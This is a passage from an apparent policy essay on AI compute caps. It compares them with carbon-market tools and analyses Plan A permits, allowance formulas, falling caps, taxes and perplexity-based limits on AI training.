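Each side would also worry about growing more slowly than the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a contributor to *AI 2040*, gives the example of an American economy growing 150% a year while China's grows 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start. Negotiators who fear falling behind will probably find it easier to agree on a looser cap for both sides than a tighter one.

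*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for having no procedure for settling such disputes. In the scenario, the American and Chinese leaders "bargain and threaten" until they agree, and countries have influence in proportion to their bargaining power. It argues that there is little reason to expect wise decisions from this arrangement. One of the plan's authors replied that they would welcome a better structure, and that even a loose agreement would be better than the present situation.

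AI companies also have some bargaining power. Bornstein and Bedi propose giving allowances away because they expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay. The threat of leaving could persuade a government to give companies more allowances than they need, as European governments did for their steelmakers in 2005.

### Overlapping rules and export quotas

Other rules on AI could loosen a compute cap by reducing demand for compute, as wind and solar subsidies loosened Europe's carbon cap, but how much depends on the kind of rule. Bornstein and Bedi mention a proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin to tax data centres' electricity at 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The tax would add less than 4 cents an hour to the cost of running an H100, or about 1.3% of the rent, so it would hardly change demand.

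A limit on what companies may do with their compute could push demand below the cap. Under the proposal by Dean and Larsen, a company that spends 66% of its compute on making models more capable might have to reduce that to 20%. Suppose such a company used 100 units before the rule and an aggregate cap allows it 80. If it doesn't find new uses for the 46 units freed, it will use 54 and its allowances will be worth nothing. The aggregate cap would then have no effect, although the limit on use might restrain capability more than the cap was meant to. With customer demand as strong as it was in 2026, most of the freed compute would probably go to customers, and the cap would bind.

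The closest thing to a real compute quota was an American limit on chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted a rule that would have limited most countries to chips equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s each over about three years, with exceptions. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply, so there is little evidence of whether buyers would have used up their quotas.

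In January 2026, the Commerce Department opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, but capped the volume at half of what American customers received. In late February, Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned any revenue from these sales and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Chinese companies had been eager to buy the chips, but the quota was not binding at that point because American licensing and China's import policy were both stricter. This evidence is limited, since it comes from the first weeks of one quota and concerns who receives chips rather than how many exist.

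### Fourfold growth in Plan A

The AI Futures Project proposes a cap that rises very quickly. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The countries in the deal confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and limit growth in the production of robots and compute to fourfold a year. Companies need tradable permits. In 2032, the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

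Fourfold growth is faster than almost any measured trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, growing about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows the ratio of a cap to the stock of chips if the two start equal and the cap grows fourfold a year.

| Yearly growth of the stock | After one year | After three years | After five years |
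|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.0 | 8.0 | 32 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 3.3-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 5-fold | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If the stock grew threefold a year, as it did in 2025, the cap would be 4.2 times the stock after five years. Permits would be nearly worthless unless buyers expected growth to speed up.

The plan forecasts much faster growth, on the assumption that AI will do most of the work. Astral Codex Ten describes AI systems as capable as the best human experts, eventually numbering in the billions, that raise economic growth to double-digit and then triple-digit rates. Permit revenue would fund a "citizen's dividend" for everyone. Because most prices collapse, the dividend would rise with compute production, from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. According to a footnote quoted by a reader of the group's announcement,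 world output would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses official tables of what each American industry buys from the others to estimate that physical output would double about once a year if machines did all the work. If price-performance also kept improving at 49% a year, such an economy could roughly triple its production of computing power each year without devoting a larger share of its output to chips. Plan A allows faster growth than that, at fourfold a year.

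The cap would bind only if something grew faster than it does in this calculation. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* argues that the yearly doubling is too conservative because it assumes today's production methods, which companies chose when labour was expensive. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the supply of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. Chip makers could also take a growing share of the economy's resources, as they have in recent years.

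*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) offers a reason to expect expensive permits, but its model would predict them only if companies could build more than the cap allowed. In the model, production needs both physical equipment and thinking, and neither can easily replace the other. Once AI makes thinking plentiful, equipment such as chips and robots becomes the bottleneck, and its owners receive a growing share of all income. Scarce chips do not make a cap bind, however. If factories can't raise production fourfold in a year, the income goes to the owners of chips and factories, and the permits stay cheap.

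The starting level of a cap matters as much as its growth rate. The United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if its share of the stock was 72%. If Plan A's 5 billion refers to chips in use at the end of 2032, American stock would reach it with average growth of only 2.3-fold a year. At the threefold rate of 2025, it would reach that level in early 2031. The cap would then bind even though growth stayed well below fourfold, because the cap started well below the trend.

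It isn't entirely clear that the cap is fourfold. In July 2026, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. The written summary (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) describes countries limiting growth to one doubling a year. If the stock of chips would otherwise keep growing threefold a year, that cap would bind almost immediately, and after five years it would allow only about an eighth of the chips that would otherwise exist. Permits would be very expensive under this cap but cheap under a fourfold one.

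A cap of fourfold growth a year would start close to the current trend for humanoid robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that factories made about 16,000 of them in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months, or fourfold a year, though from a tiny base. Production of four-legged robots was doubling every ten months, or about 2.3-fold a year, and production of robotic arms was doubling only every eight years.

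Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists overly optimistic economic projections among the ten most common objections to the plan. Mowshowitz agrees that the projections are too optimistic, though not crazy, and thinks the plan would still work if AI had a much smaller effect on the economy. That seems right for the inspections and the limits on AI capabilities, but the permits would bring in little money if growth were slower, so the dividend would need another source of funding. A cap set above demand would do less harm to the plan's safety aims than to the dividend. The plan is meant to make AI progress come mainly from more computing power, and to slow down research on algorithms instead. If compute grew threefold a year under a fourfold cap, its growth would be below the rate the plan treats as acceptable.

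Plan A has a more cautious rule for ordinary consumer hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments would act only once production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. They would then cap the number of consumer chips, require designs that can't train AI, or do both, with the cap applying only to chips that can train AI. Governments would adopt this cap only when demand was approaching the danger level, so it couldn't stay above demand for years by accident.

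### Allowances that rise with use

Bornstein and Bedi's scheme for inference has a more basic problem, which is that it may not fix a total at all. It gives each company allowances according to the formula

allowances = operations × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the electrical power that an efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but a regulator can raise it for companies that use clean energy or lower it for those that break the rules. A company whose chips match the benchmark gets enough allowances for the number of operations in the formula. If that number is the company's current use, its allowances double whenever its use doubles. The scheme is then what economists call a performance standard, which rewards companies for using less power per operation but does not limit the total number of operations.

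If the number of operations comes from past years, the same formula can be extremely strict. Bornstein and Bedi mention the European practice of averaging the last two years. Suppose companies used 1 unit two years ago and 3 last year, and would use 9 this year. The average gives them 2. If they use only what they receive, their allocation is 2.5 next year and settles near 2.3, even though demand triples every year. The choice of years therefore decides whether the scheme imposes no limit or almost stops growth. European regulators adjust allocations when production changes by enough, which would put the result somewhere between the two.

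Oversupply could come from an outdated benchmark. Suppose three companies perform 100 units of computation each and need 80, 100 and 120 units of power, 300 in all. The regulator sets the benchmark at 90% of the average, as California does for some products, and issues 270 allowances, each covering one unit of power, so the companies are 30 short. A year later, chips are 40% more efficient, and the same computation needs only 214 units of power. If the regulator still uses last year's benchmark, there are 56 spare allowances. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, but it falls only if someone updates it. They also expect a falling benchmark to reduce the total number of operations, but it might not, because more efficient chips need fewer allowances for each operation.

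They prove that a company always uses fewer operations under their scheme than without it. The proof assumes that companies can buy or sell as many allowances as they like at a fixed price above zero. In their model, a company with s = 1 and a cost of 0.01 per operation uses 10 operations. If allowances also cost 0.01 per operation, it uses about 7.1. Suppose every company is like this one and receives enough allowances for 10 operations. Each wants to sell about 2.9 and nobody wants to buy, so the price falls to zero and they all go back to using 10 operations. The scheme therefore reduces computation only if allowances are scarce enough to have a price above zero.

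### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph's proposal does cap the total number of permits available for high-stakes training runs in each period. A regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes, using compute and other signs of capability. Developers could trade permits, and the government would auction at least some of them. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and set a multiplier, so that developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute.

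The cap allows total compute equal to the number of permits divided by the average multiplier. Suppose there are 100 permits and developers want to use 150 units of compute. With an average multiplier of 1, they can use only 100 units, so permits are scarce. With an average of 0.8, they can use 125. If the average falls to 0.5, the permits would cover 200 units, so developers need only 75 permits and 25 are left over. The cap no longer binds, even though nobody has voted to raise it.

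This is partly what Christoph intends. If the multipliers measure risk accurately, halving them means each unit of compute is half as dangerous, so 150 units carry less risk than 100 did before. But evaluators might be generous, especially if they depend on developers for work or their government wants its companies to win. Low multipliers would then loosen the cap without making anything safer, as outside credits loosened Europe's carbon cap. Christoph compares the multipliers to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, and acknowledges that gaming is a problem for those rules too.

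Christoph notes that regulators tightened the cap after the early oversupply of allowances in Europe, and that emissions in the scheme have since fallen by about 47%. Much of that fall would have happened without the scheme, since the review by Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues estimated that it reduced emissions by about 7% on average.

The cap could also end up above demand because of how a high-stakes run is defined. Christoph warns that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold, and better algorithms would also bring runs below it. If a regulator had defined high-stakes runs by compute alone, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, Anthropic would have needed no permits for most of its Claude models. Developers would then need fewer permits, and the price could collapse even in a year when they used more compute than ever.

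## Ways to keep a compute cap effective

Carbon regulators have spent more than a decade repairing oversupplied markets, and most of their tools would also work on a compute cap that ended up above demand. But a compute cap can also fail while it binds, because better algorithms increase the harm from each unit of compute, and carbon regulators have never had to fix that problem. A compute cap meant to limit AI capability needs remedies for both failures.

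### How carbon regulators removed surpluses

The EU first held back 900 million allowances that governments were due to auction between 2014 and 2016, planning to sell them in 2019 and 2020. The price rose from about €5 to about €8, then fell back to around €5 in 2016. A delay changes little because firms can bank allowances, and traders who expect the held-back allowances to return already count them in today's price.

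The EU then created the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in January 2019. Each year the European Commission counts the allowances in circulation (those firms have saved but not yet used) and adjusts the next year's auctions by a fixed rule. EcoPolitic's *The European Commission has revealed how many carbon credits will be additionally withdrawn from the market* gives the levels that trigger an adjustment.

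| Allowances in circulation | Change to the next year's auctions |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Withhold 24% of the number in circulation |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Withhold the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | Release 100 million from the reserve |

The EU raised the withdrawal rate from 12% to 24% and, according to Europex's *Market Stability Reserve*, has extended the higher rate to the end of 2030. Since 2023 it has also cancelled any allowances in the reserve above a set number, so firms that cut emissions during the surplus no longer simply leave more allowances for others to use later.

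The surplus shrank slowly and unevenly. It grew from 1.39 billion allowances to 1.58 billion in the pandemic year of 2020, although the reserve was already withdrawing allowances (European Commission, 2021). By the end of 2025 it had fallen to about 1.023 billion, so 190 million allowances will go into the reserve between September 2026 and August 2027 (EUCLIME, 2026). The 2025 surplus was half that of 2013.

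The allowance price rose much sooner, from about €8 at the start of 2018, when the EU was agreeing the tougher rules, to about €25 by the end of that year, before the reserve had withdrawn any allowances. Firms were paying more because they now expected allowances to become scarcer. The price passed €100 in February 2023, though a stricter climate target and a gas shortage also pushed it up.

In April 2026 the Commission responded to high energy prices by proposing to stop cancelling allowances in the reserve indefinitely. Governments and the European Parliament agreed in October to keep cancelling them, but only above 700 million instead of 400 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). The mechanism had by then cancelled more than 3 billion. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78.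 The larger stock is meant to guard against a shortage in the late 2030s and early 2040s, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. In July the Commission had also proposed a wider revision that covers the reserve's rules (Teraz.sk's *Štáty EÚ sa dohodli na pozícii o úprave trhovej stabilizačnej rezervy* (2026)).

The north-eastern American states in RGGI used a simpler method. They cut the cap by 45% in 2014 and lowered the caps for the following years by about 140 million more allowances, to offset those that firms had already banked. The auction price rose from about $2 in 2012 to $7.50 at the end of 2015, then fell to about $2.50 by the middle of 2017 as emissions kept falling. Most of the states now also withhold up to a tenth of their allowances whenever the price drops below a trigger price that rises every year.

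A minimum auction price, or price floor, is a blunter way to do this. Since 2012, California has not sold allowances at auction below a floor that started at $10 and rises by 5% a year plus inflation. In May 2016, firms bought only about a tenth of the allowances on offer, and the price stayed close to the floor. The floor kept the unsold allowances off the market without the state having to make a new decision.

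In 2013 Britain began taxing the carbon in power stations' fuel on top of the European allowance price. The rate of this tax, called carbon price support, has been about £18 a tonne of CO2 since 2015, several times the price of an EU allowance then. Coal supplied around 40% of British electricity in 2012 and about 2% in 2019, though cheap gas, renewables and pollution rules also helped. While Britain belonged to the EU scheme, each tonne its power stations cut left an allowance that a firm elsewhere could use. A country that taxed compute on top of an international cap would likewise leave more allowances for its rivals.

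### Removing a surplus of compute allowances

Withdrawing or cancelling spare allowances would also work for compute if a bad forecast or a slump in investment left too many, but the regulator would have to act much faster. A reserve that withdraws 24% of the surplus each year takes two and a half years to halve it, even if no new surplus arrives. In that time, algorithms that triple in efficiency each year would become about 16 times as efficient, so companies could do much more with their remaining allowances. At that rate, algorithms would become 243 times as efficient over the five years RGGI took to cut its cap.

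A fixed trigger, such as 833 million allowances, would also become outdated quickly. A surplus equal to ten months of use today would cover little more than three months once use had tripled, so the trigger would have to be a fraction of yearly use.

Regulators could stop unused allowances from building up by letting them expire, but RECLAIM, the Californian smog market that did this, had no reserve to draw on when credits ran short. As a compromise, saved allowances could lose value at the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, an allowance for one operation would cover a third of an operation after a year, so saving it would bring no extra effective compute.

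A price floor protects against a slack cap more directly. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, the cap of 1.2 was far above the 0.69 units that users wanted once the hardware cost had fallen to 0.7 and algorithms had tripled in efficiency. If the government refuses to sell allowances below 0.3, an operation costs 1.0 and users want only 0.58 units. The cap still doesn't bind, but the floor cuts computation by about a sixth.

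A price floor does little to offset better algorithms. In this example, it lowers effective compute from 2.07 to 1.73, still well above the starting level of 1. It also has little effect on laboratories that are racing each other. With an elasticity of 0.1, the same floor would reduce their compute use by less than 4%. A floor works only if the government sells most of the allowances. Under Bornstein and Bedi's plan to give them away, companies could sell their spare allowances to each other at any price.

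### A cap that falls as algorithms improve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made an early case for a falling cap in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He wanted governments to limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and to lower the limit over the following years to make up for better algorithms.

To hold effective compute constant, the cap must fall by the same factor as efficiency rises. In the worked example with an elasticity of 1, a hardware cost of 0.7 and algorithms three times as efficient, a cap of a third of a unit of computation keeps effective compute at 1. The demand formula then gives a total price of 1 ÷ ⅓ = 3 per operation, of which 0.7 pays for hardware and 2.3 for the allowance. The total is 3 at any elasticity, because the price of a unit of effective compute must stay at its starting level and an operation now yields three units. The table continues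 the example for two more years, with hardware costs falling 30% a year and demand otherwise unchanged.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Cap needed | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.037 |
| Hardware cost of an operation | 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Allowance price | 0 | 2.3 | 8.5 | 26.7 |
| Total price of an operation | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

Renting an H100 for an hour cost $2.74 in October 2026. On this path, the same amount of computation would cost about $74 after three years, nearly all of it for allowances. A compute cap that kept up with threefold annual gains would fall by 67% a year, a steeper decline than carbon regulators have ever tried. The EU's cap currently falls by 4.3% of a fixed base figure each year, and RGGI's fell by 2.5% a year after the cut in 2014.

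A ratchet on all AI use would also freeze the benefits of AI, so hospitals and offices could get no more from it in year three than in year zero. Companies would also have to keep replacing older models, which take about as many operations to run as they did when they were new. A ratchet is therefore easier to defend for training or research than for all computing.

Lowering a training limit every year can work for some years, but eventually the limit covers training runs too small for inspectors to detect. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that fell threefold a year would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years. A single H100 at full speed could exceed that in about seven weeks, for around $3,000 at the October 2026 price.

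### Who measures the rate

If the regulator lowers the cap h-fold a year while algorithms improve g-fold a year, effective compute changes by a factor of (g/h)ᵗ over t years. The table shows this factor after three years.

| True yearly gain | Cap falls 3-fold a year | Cap falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.13 | 0.003 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 0.03 |
| 10-fold | 37 | 1 |

All three rates in the left-hand column are within or close to the range of published estimates. If the regulator assumes threefold gains and actual gains are tenfold, effective compute under the cap rises 37-fold. That is about 23 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at seven points per tripling. If the regulator assumes tenfold gains and actual gains are threefold, users lose 97% of the effective compute they had.

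A cap that falls too fast causes high prices and lobbying within months, while one that falls too slowly causes no complaints and, with an elasticity near 1, can't be detected from the allowance price either. Politicians can quickly loosen a cap that is too tight, but nobody can untrain a dangerous model that companies have already copied. That is a safety reason to prefer a cap that is too tight over one that is too loose. The risk is that high prices lead governments to weaken or abandon the scheme, as when the Californian regulator took power stations out of RECLAIM and the EU weakened its cancellation rule in 2026.

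The companies know most about the rate and would have reason to understate it, since a higher figure would reduce their allowances. European industries were in the same position when they reported the emissions that would decide their free allocations. Outsiders can't easily estimate the rate while training compute is secret. Before Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, anyone who assumed 10²⁷ would have underestimated the company's efficiency at least tenfold.

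Congress or a treaty could fix in advance how fast the cap falls, which would be predictable, but the rate would almost certainly be wrong. An agency could review the rate every year, but that would give companies an annual chance to lobby. The cap could also follow an automatic rule like the EU reserve's, triggered by test scores instead of surplus allowances. If the best score on a fixed set of tests rose by seven points in a year while the cap on training compute stayed the same, the rule would cut the cap to a third of its level. The cut would come after the more capable models existed, so the cap would have to start well below the level that worried the regulator.

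### A tax or a cap

Instead of issuing allowances, a government could tax each operation and let companies carry out as many operations as they like. A tax and a cap differ mainly when hardware gets cheap. In the worked example with an elasticity of 1, a tax of 0.3 and a cap of 1 have the same effect when hardware costs 0.7 per operation, because users pay 1.0 per operation and carry out one unit under either policy.

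| Hardware cost of an operation | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations with no policy | 1.43 | 3.33 | 10 | unlimited |
| Operations with a tax of 0.3 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 3.33 |
| Operations with a cap of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Allowance price under the cap | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |

As hardware becomes nearly free, users pay almost nothing but the tax, so use rises towards a finite limit of k·τ^(−e)·A^(e−1), where τ is the tax. Under the cap, use stays the same and the allowance price rises by as much as hardware costs fall. If people want more AI at a given price (a higher k), use also rises under a tax but not under a cap. In a slump, the tax still discourages use, while the cap may have no effect.

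Neither a constant tax nor a constant cap adjusts for algorithmic progress. If hardware costs stay the same, effective compute grows in proportion to A^e under the tax and to A under the cap, as long as the cap keeps binding. If algorithmic efficiency triples, effective compute rises 1.7-fold under the tax when e is 0.5 and 5.2-fold when e is 1.5, compared with 3-fold under the cap. To hold effective compute level, the tax would have to rise as steeply as the allowance price in the ratchet example, and the regulator would need the same estimate of algorithmic progress as for the ratchet.

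The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a price beats a quantity in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). The regulator has to choose before knowing how much it will cost firms to cut back. Suppose that with every unit firms cut, the cost of cutting the next one rises by 1 and the benefit to society falls by 3. If cutting turns out to cost 1 more per unit than the regulator expected, the ideal response is to cut a quarter of a unit less. A cap allows no response, so firms cut a quarter of a unit too much. Under a tax they cut a whole unit less, which is three quarters of a unit too little. Losses grow with the square of the error, so the tax does nine times as much damage as the cap. With the two slopes swapped, the cap does nine times as much damage as the tax. In general,

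advantage of a tax over a cap = σ²·(c − b) / (2c²)

where c is how steeply the cost of cutting rises, b is how steeply the benefit falls and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about cost.

Many economists prefer a tax for carbon because warming depends on the total emitted over decades, so each extra tonne emitted in a given year does about the same harm as the last. If a compute cap is meant to save electricity, the same reasoning favours a tax. If AI becomes dangerous quite suddenly above some level of capability, the harm from extra capability rises steeply near that level, and a firm limit is better. But a cap on operations limits only one of the things that determine capability, whereas Weitzman's analysis assumes that the cap limits the harmful quantity itself.

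A compute cap can be combined with a price floor, so that the cap limits use if demand grows faster than expected and the floor still discourages some use if demand collapses.

### Counting effective compute

Lawmakers could set the cap in effective compute, so that a company with better algorithms needs more allowances for each operation. Carbon markets similarly count a tonne of methane as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The methane factor comes from physics and is the same for every firm, but algorithmic efficiency differs between companies and is usually secret.

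A single factor for the whole industry would favour the most efficient companies. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft was 60 times as efficient as small developers and DeepSeek 2.3 times, so each of Microsoft's allowances would buy about 26 times as much effective compute as one of DeepSeek's. Separate factors would be fairer and would remove the reward for research that weakens the cap, since an algorithm that saved operations would no longer save allowances. In the earlier example, each saved operation was worth 4.05 in the third year of an ordinary cap. With separate factors, it would be worth only the hardware cost of 0.34.

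A company could cheat by making its models look inefficient. A regulator would also need the efficiency factor before a training run began, when nobody knows how well a new method will work. It could make a provisional estimate and correct it afterwards, but by then the model would already exist.

### Restricting research on algorithms

Slowing algorithmic progress can also keep a compute cap effective. Besides limiting training, the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, because AI could otherwise keep improving within the training limits. Inspectors can't find such research by counting chips alone, so the draft also relies on interviews and whistleblowers.

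If restrictions cut the yearly efficiency gain from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, any limit would last 2.7 times as long. No practical tightening of the limit would do as much, since a tenfold cut adds only about two years.

Enforcement would be difficult because a quarter of the past innovations Barnett counted needed hardly any computation, so a ban has to cover mathematics that a few people can do on ordinary computers. The same discoveries make AI cheaper for harmless uses, and it is often impossible to tell in advance which ones would matter for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted, but a narrow ban would miss the general improvements that erode a compute limit. Their draft also depends on enforcement beyond the United States and China. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might buy around six months before a Chinese company caught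 up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years.

### Limiting measured capability

Regulators could also limit what AI systems can do instead of limiting inputs. The AI Futures Project wants governments to use capability measurements to adjust the minimum shares of compute that companies must spend on customers and published safety research. The government would track the strongest models, including unreleased ones, on a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some of the tests should be private, to make it harder for companies to train on the answers. If capability rose too fast, the government would raise the required shares, which would correct for better algorithms without anyone having to estimate how fast they improve.

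The group's preferred long-term system would limit risk, with independent assessors judging how dangerous each company is. A rule might require each company to cause less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. If an algorithm were much safer but needed ten times as much compute, a company under a compute cap would need ten times the allowances to use it, whereas under a risk limit, using it might be the easiest way to comply. The group concedes that risk assessment is subjective and that an incompetent or hostile government could misuse it.

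Capability can be tested only once a model exists, so a limit on measured capability can stop a company from using or improving the model but only discourages the company from training it. A compute limit can block the training run in advance. The two probably work better together, with compute limits restricting which runs may start and test results used to judge whether those limits need to be lowered.

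### Perplexity limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models' capabilities. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of text, and it is available during training.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Larger training runs, better data and better algorithms all reduce perplexity. So unlike a FLOP limit, a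 perplexity limit doesn't loosen when developers find a more efficient way to pretrain a model.

OpenAI also published its own scores for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). These must be log-perplexities, since perplexity can't be below 1. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigned to the right token rose from about 37% to at least 45%.

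*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Bigger training runs also lower perplexity, so algorithms may not account for all of the faster fall. But a cap tightened in line with the trend up to 2025 could have been tightening far too slowly within months. OpenAI measured the scores on a small set of text from its own codebase, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

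Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), Pachocki considers this urgent because AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and progress might then outpace safety work. Pachocki's essay doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

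The essay itself lists four difficulties with using perplexity scores. Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens in its own way and tests on different data. A score doesn't show what a model can do, such as whether it could help build a weapon. It also misses progress outside pretraining. Finally, some text is unpredictable even in principle, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go or how much room for improvement remains.

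The third of these is the most damaging for a limit. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 is far more capable, and nearly all of the gain must have come from post-training and the shift to models that reason before answering. A perplexity limit adopted in 2023 could have held for most of that time without preventing much of the progress.

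In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when their perplexity is held fixed. The analysis covers 19 freely downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its perplexity before post-training. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A perplexity limit would therefore roughly halve the rate of progress at best. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on ordinary web text instead of code. It may not carry over to the leading companies, especially if a limit pushed them to focus entirely on post-training.

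At seven points per tripling of effective compute, 6.9 points a year corresponds to almost one tripling a year. A perplexity limit might therefore allow about as much progress as a fixed cap on training compute would if algorithms improved threefold a year. The perplexity limit would block better pretraining by any route, but it would miss some work that a compute cap covering post-training would restrict.

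*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, adds two difficulties. The first is that companies could cheat. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it gives some real tokens zero probability. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could train for some goal other than predicting the next token, or change how it divides text into tokens, and it might be unclear whether this was cheating. The auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

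The other difficulty is overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused and can take effect all at once. Under a perplexity limit, companies could keep discovering better algorithms that they weren't allowed to use in a large run. Spies could steal these, or a company could use them to catch up quickly once the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well. Under a limit on compute shares, chips could build up in the same way.

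They are less worried about some of the difficulties Pachocki lists. They think a third party could easily create a shared dataset for comparing companies. Not knowing how low perplexity can go makes it harder to decide when to impose a limit, but they believe the time to slow down is now. However, they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human researchers, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. They conclude that a perplexity limit would be weaker than other proposals but still good if a reasonable third party decides whether companies comply, though Pachocki doesn't name one.
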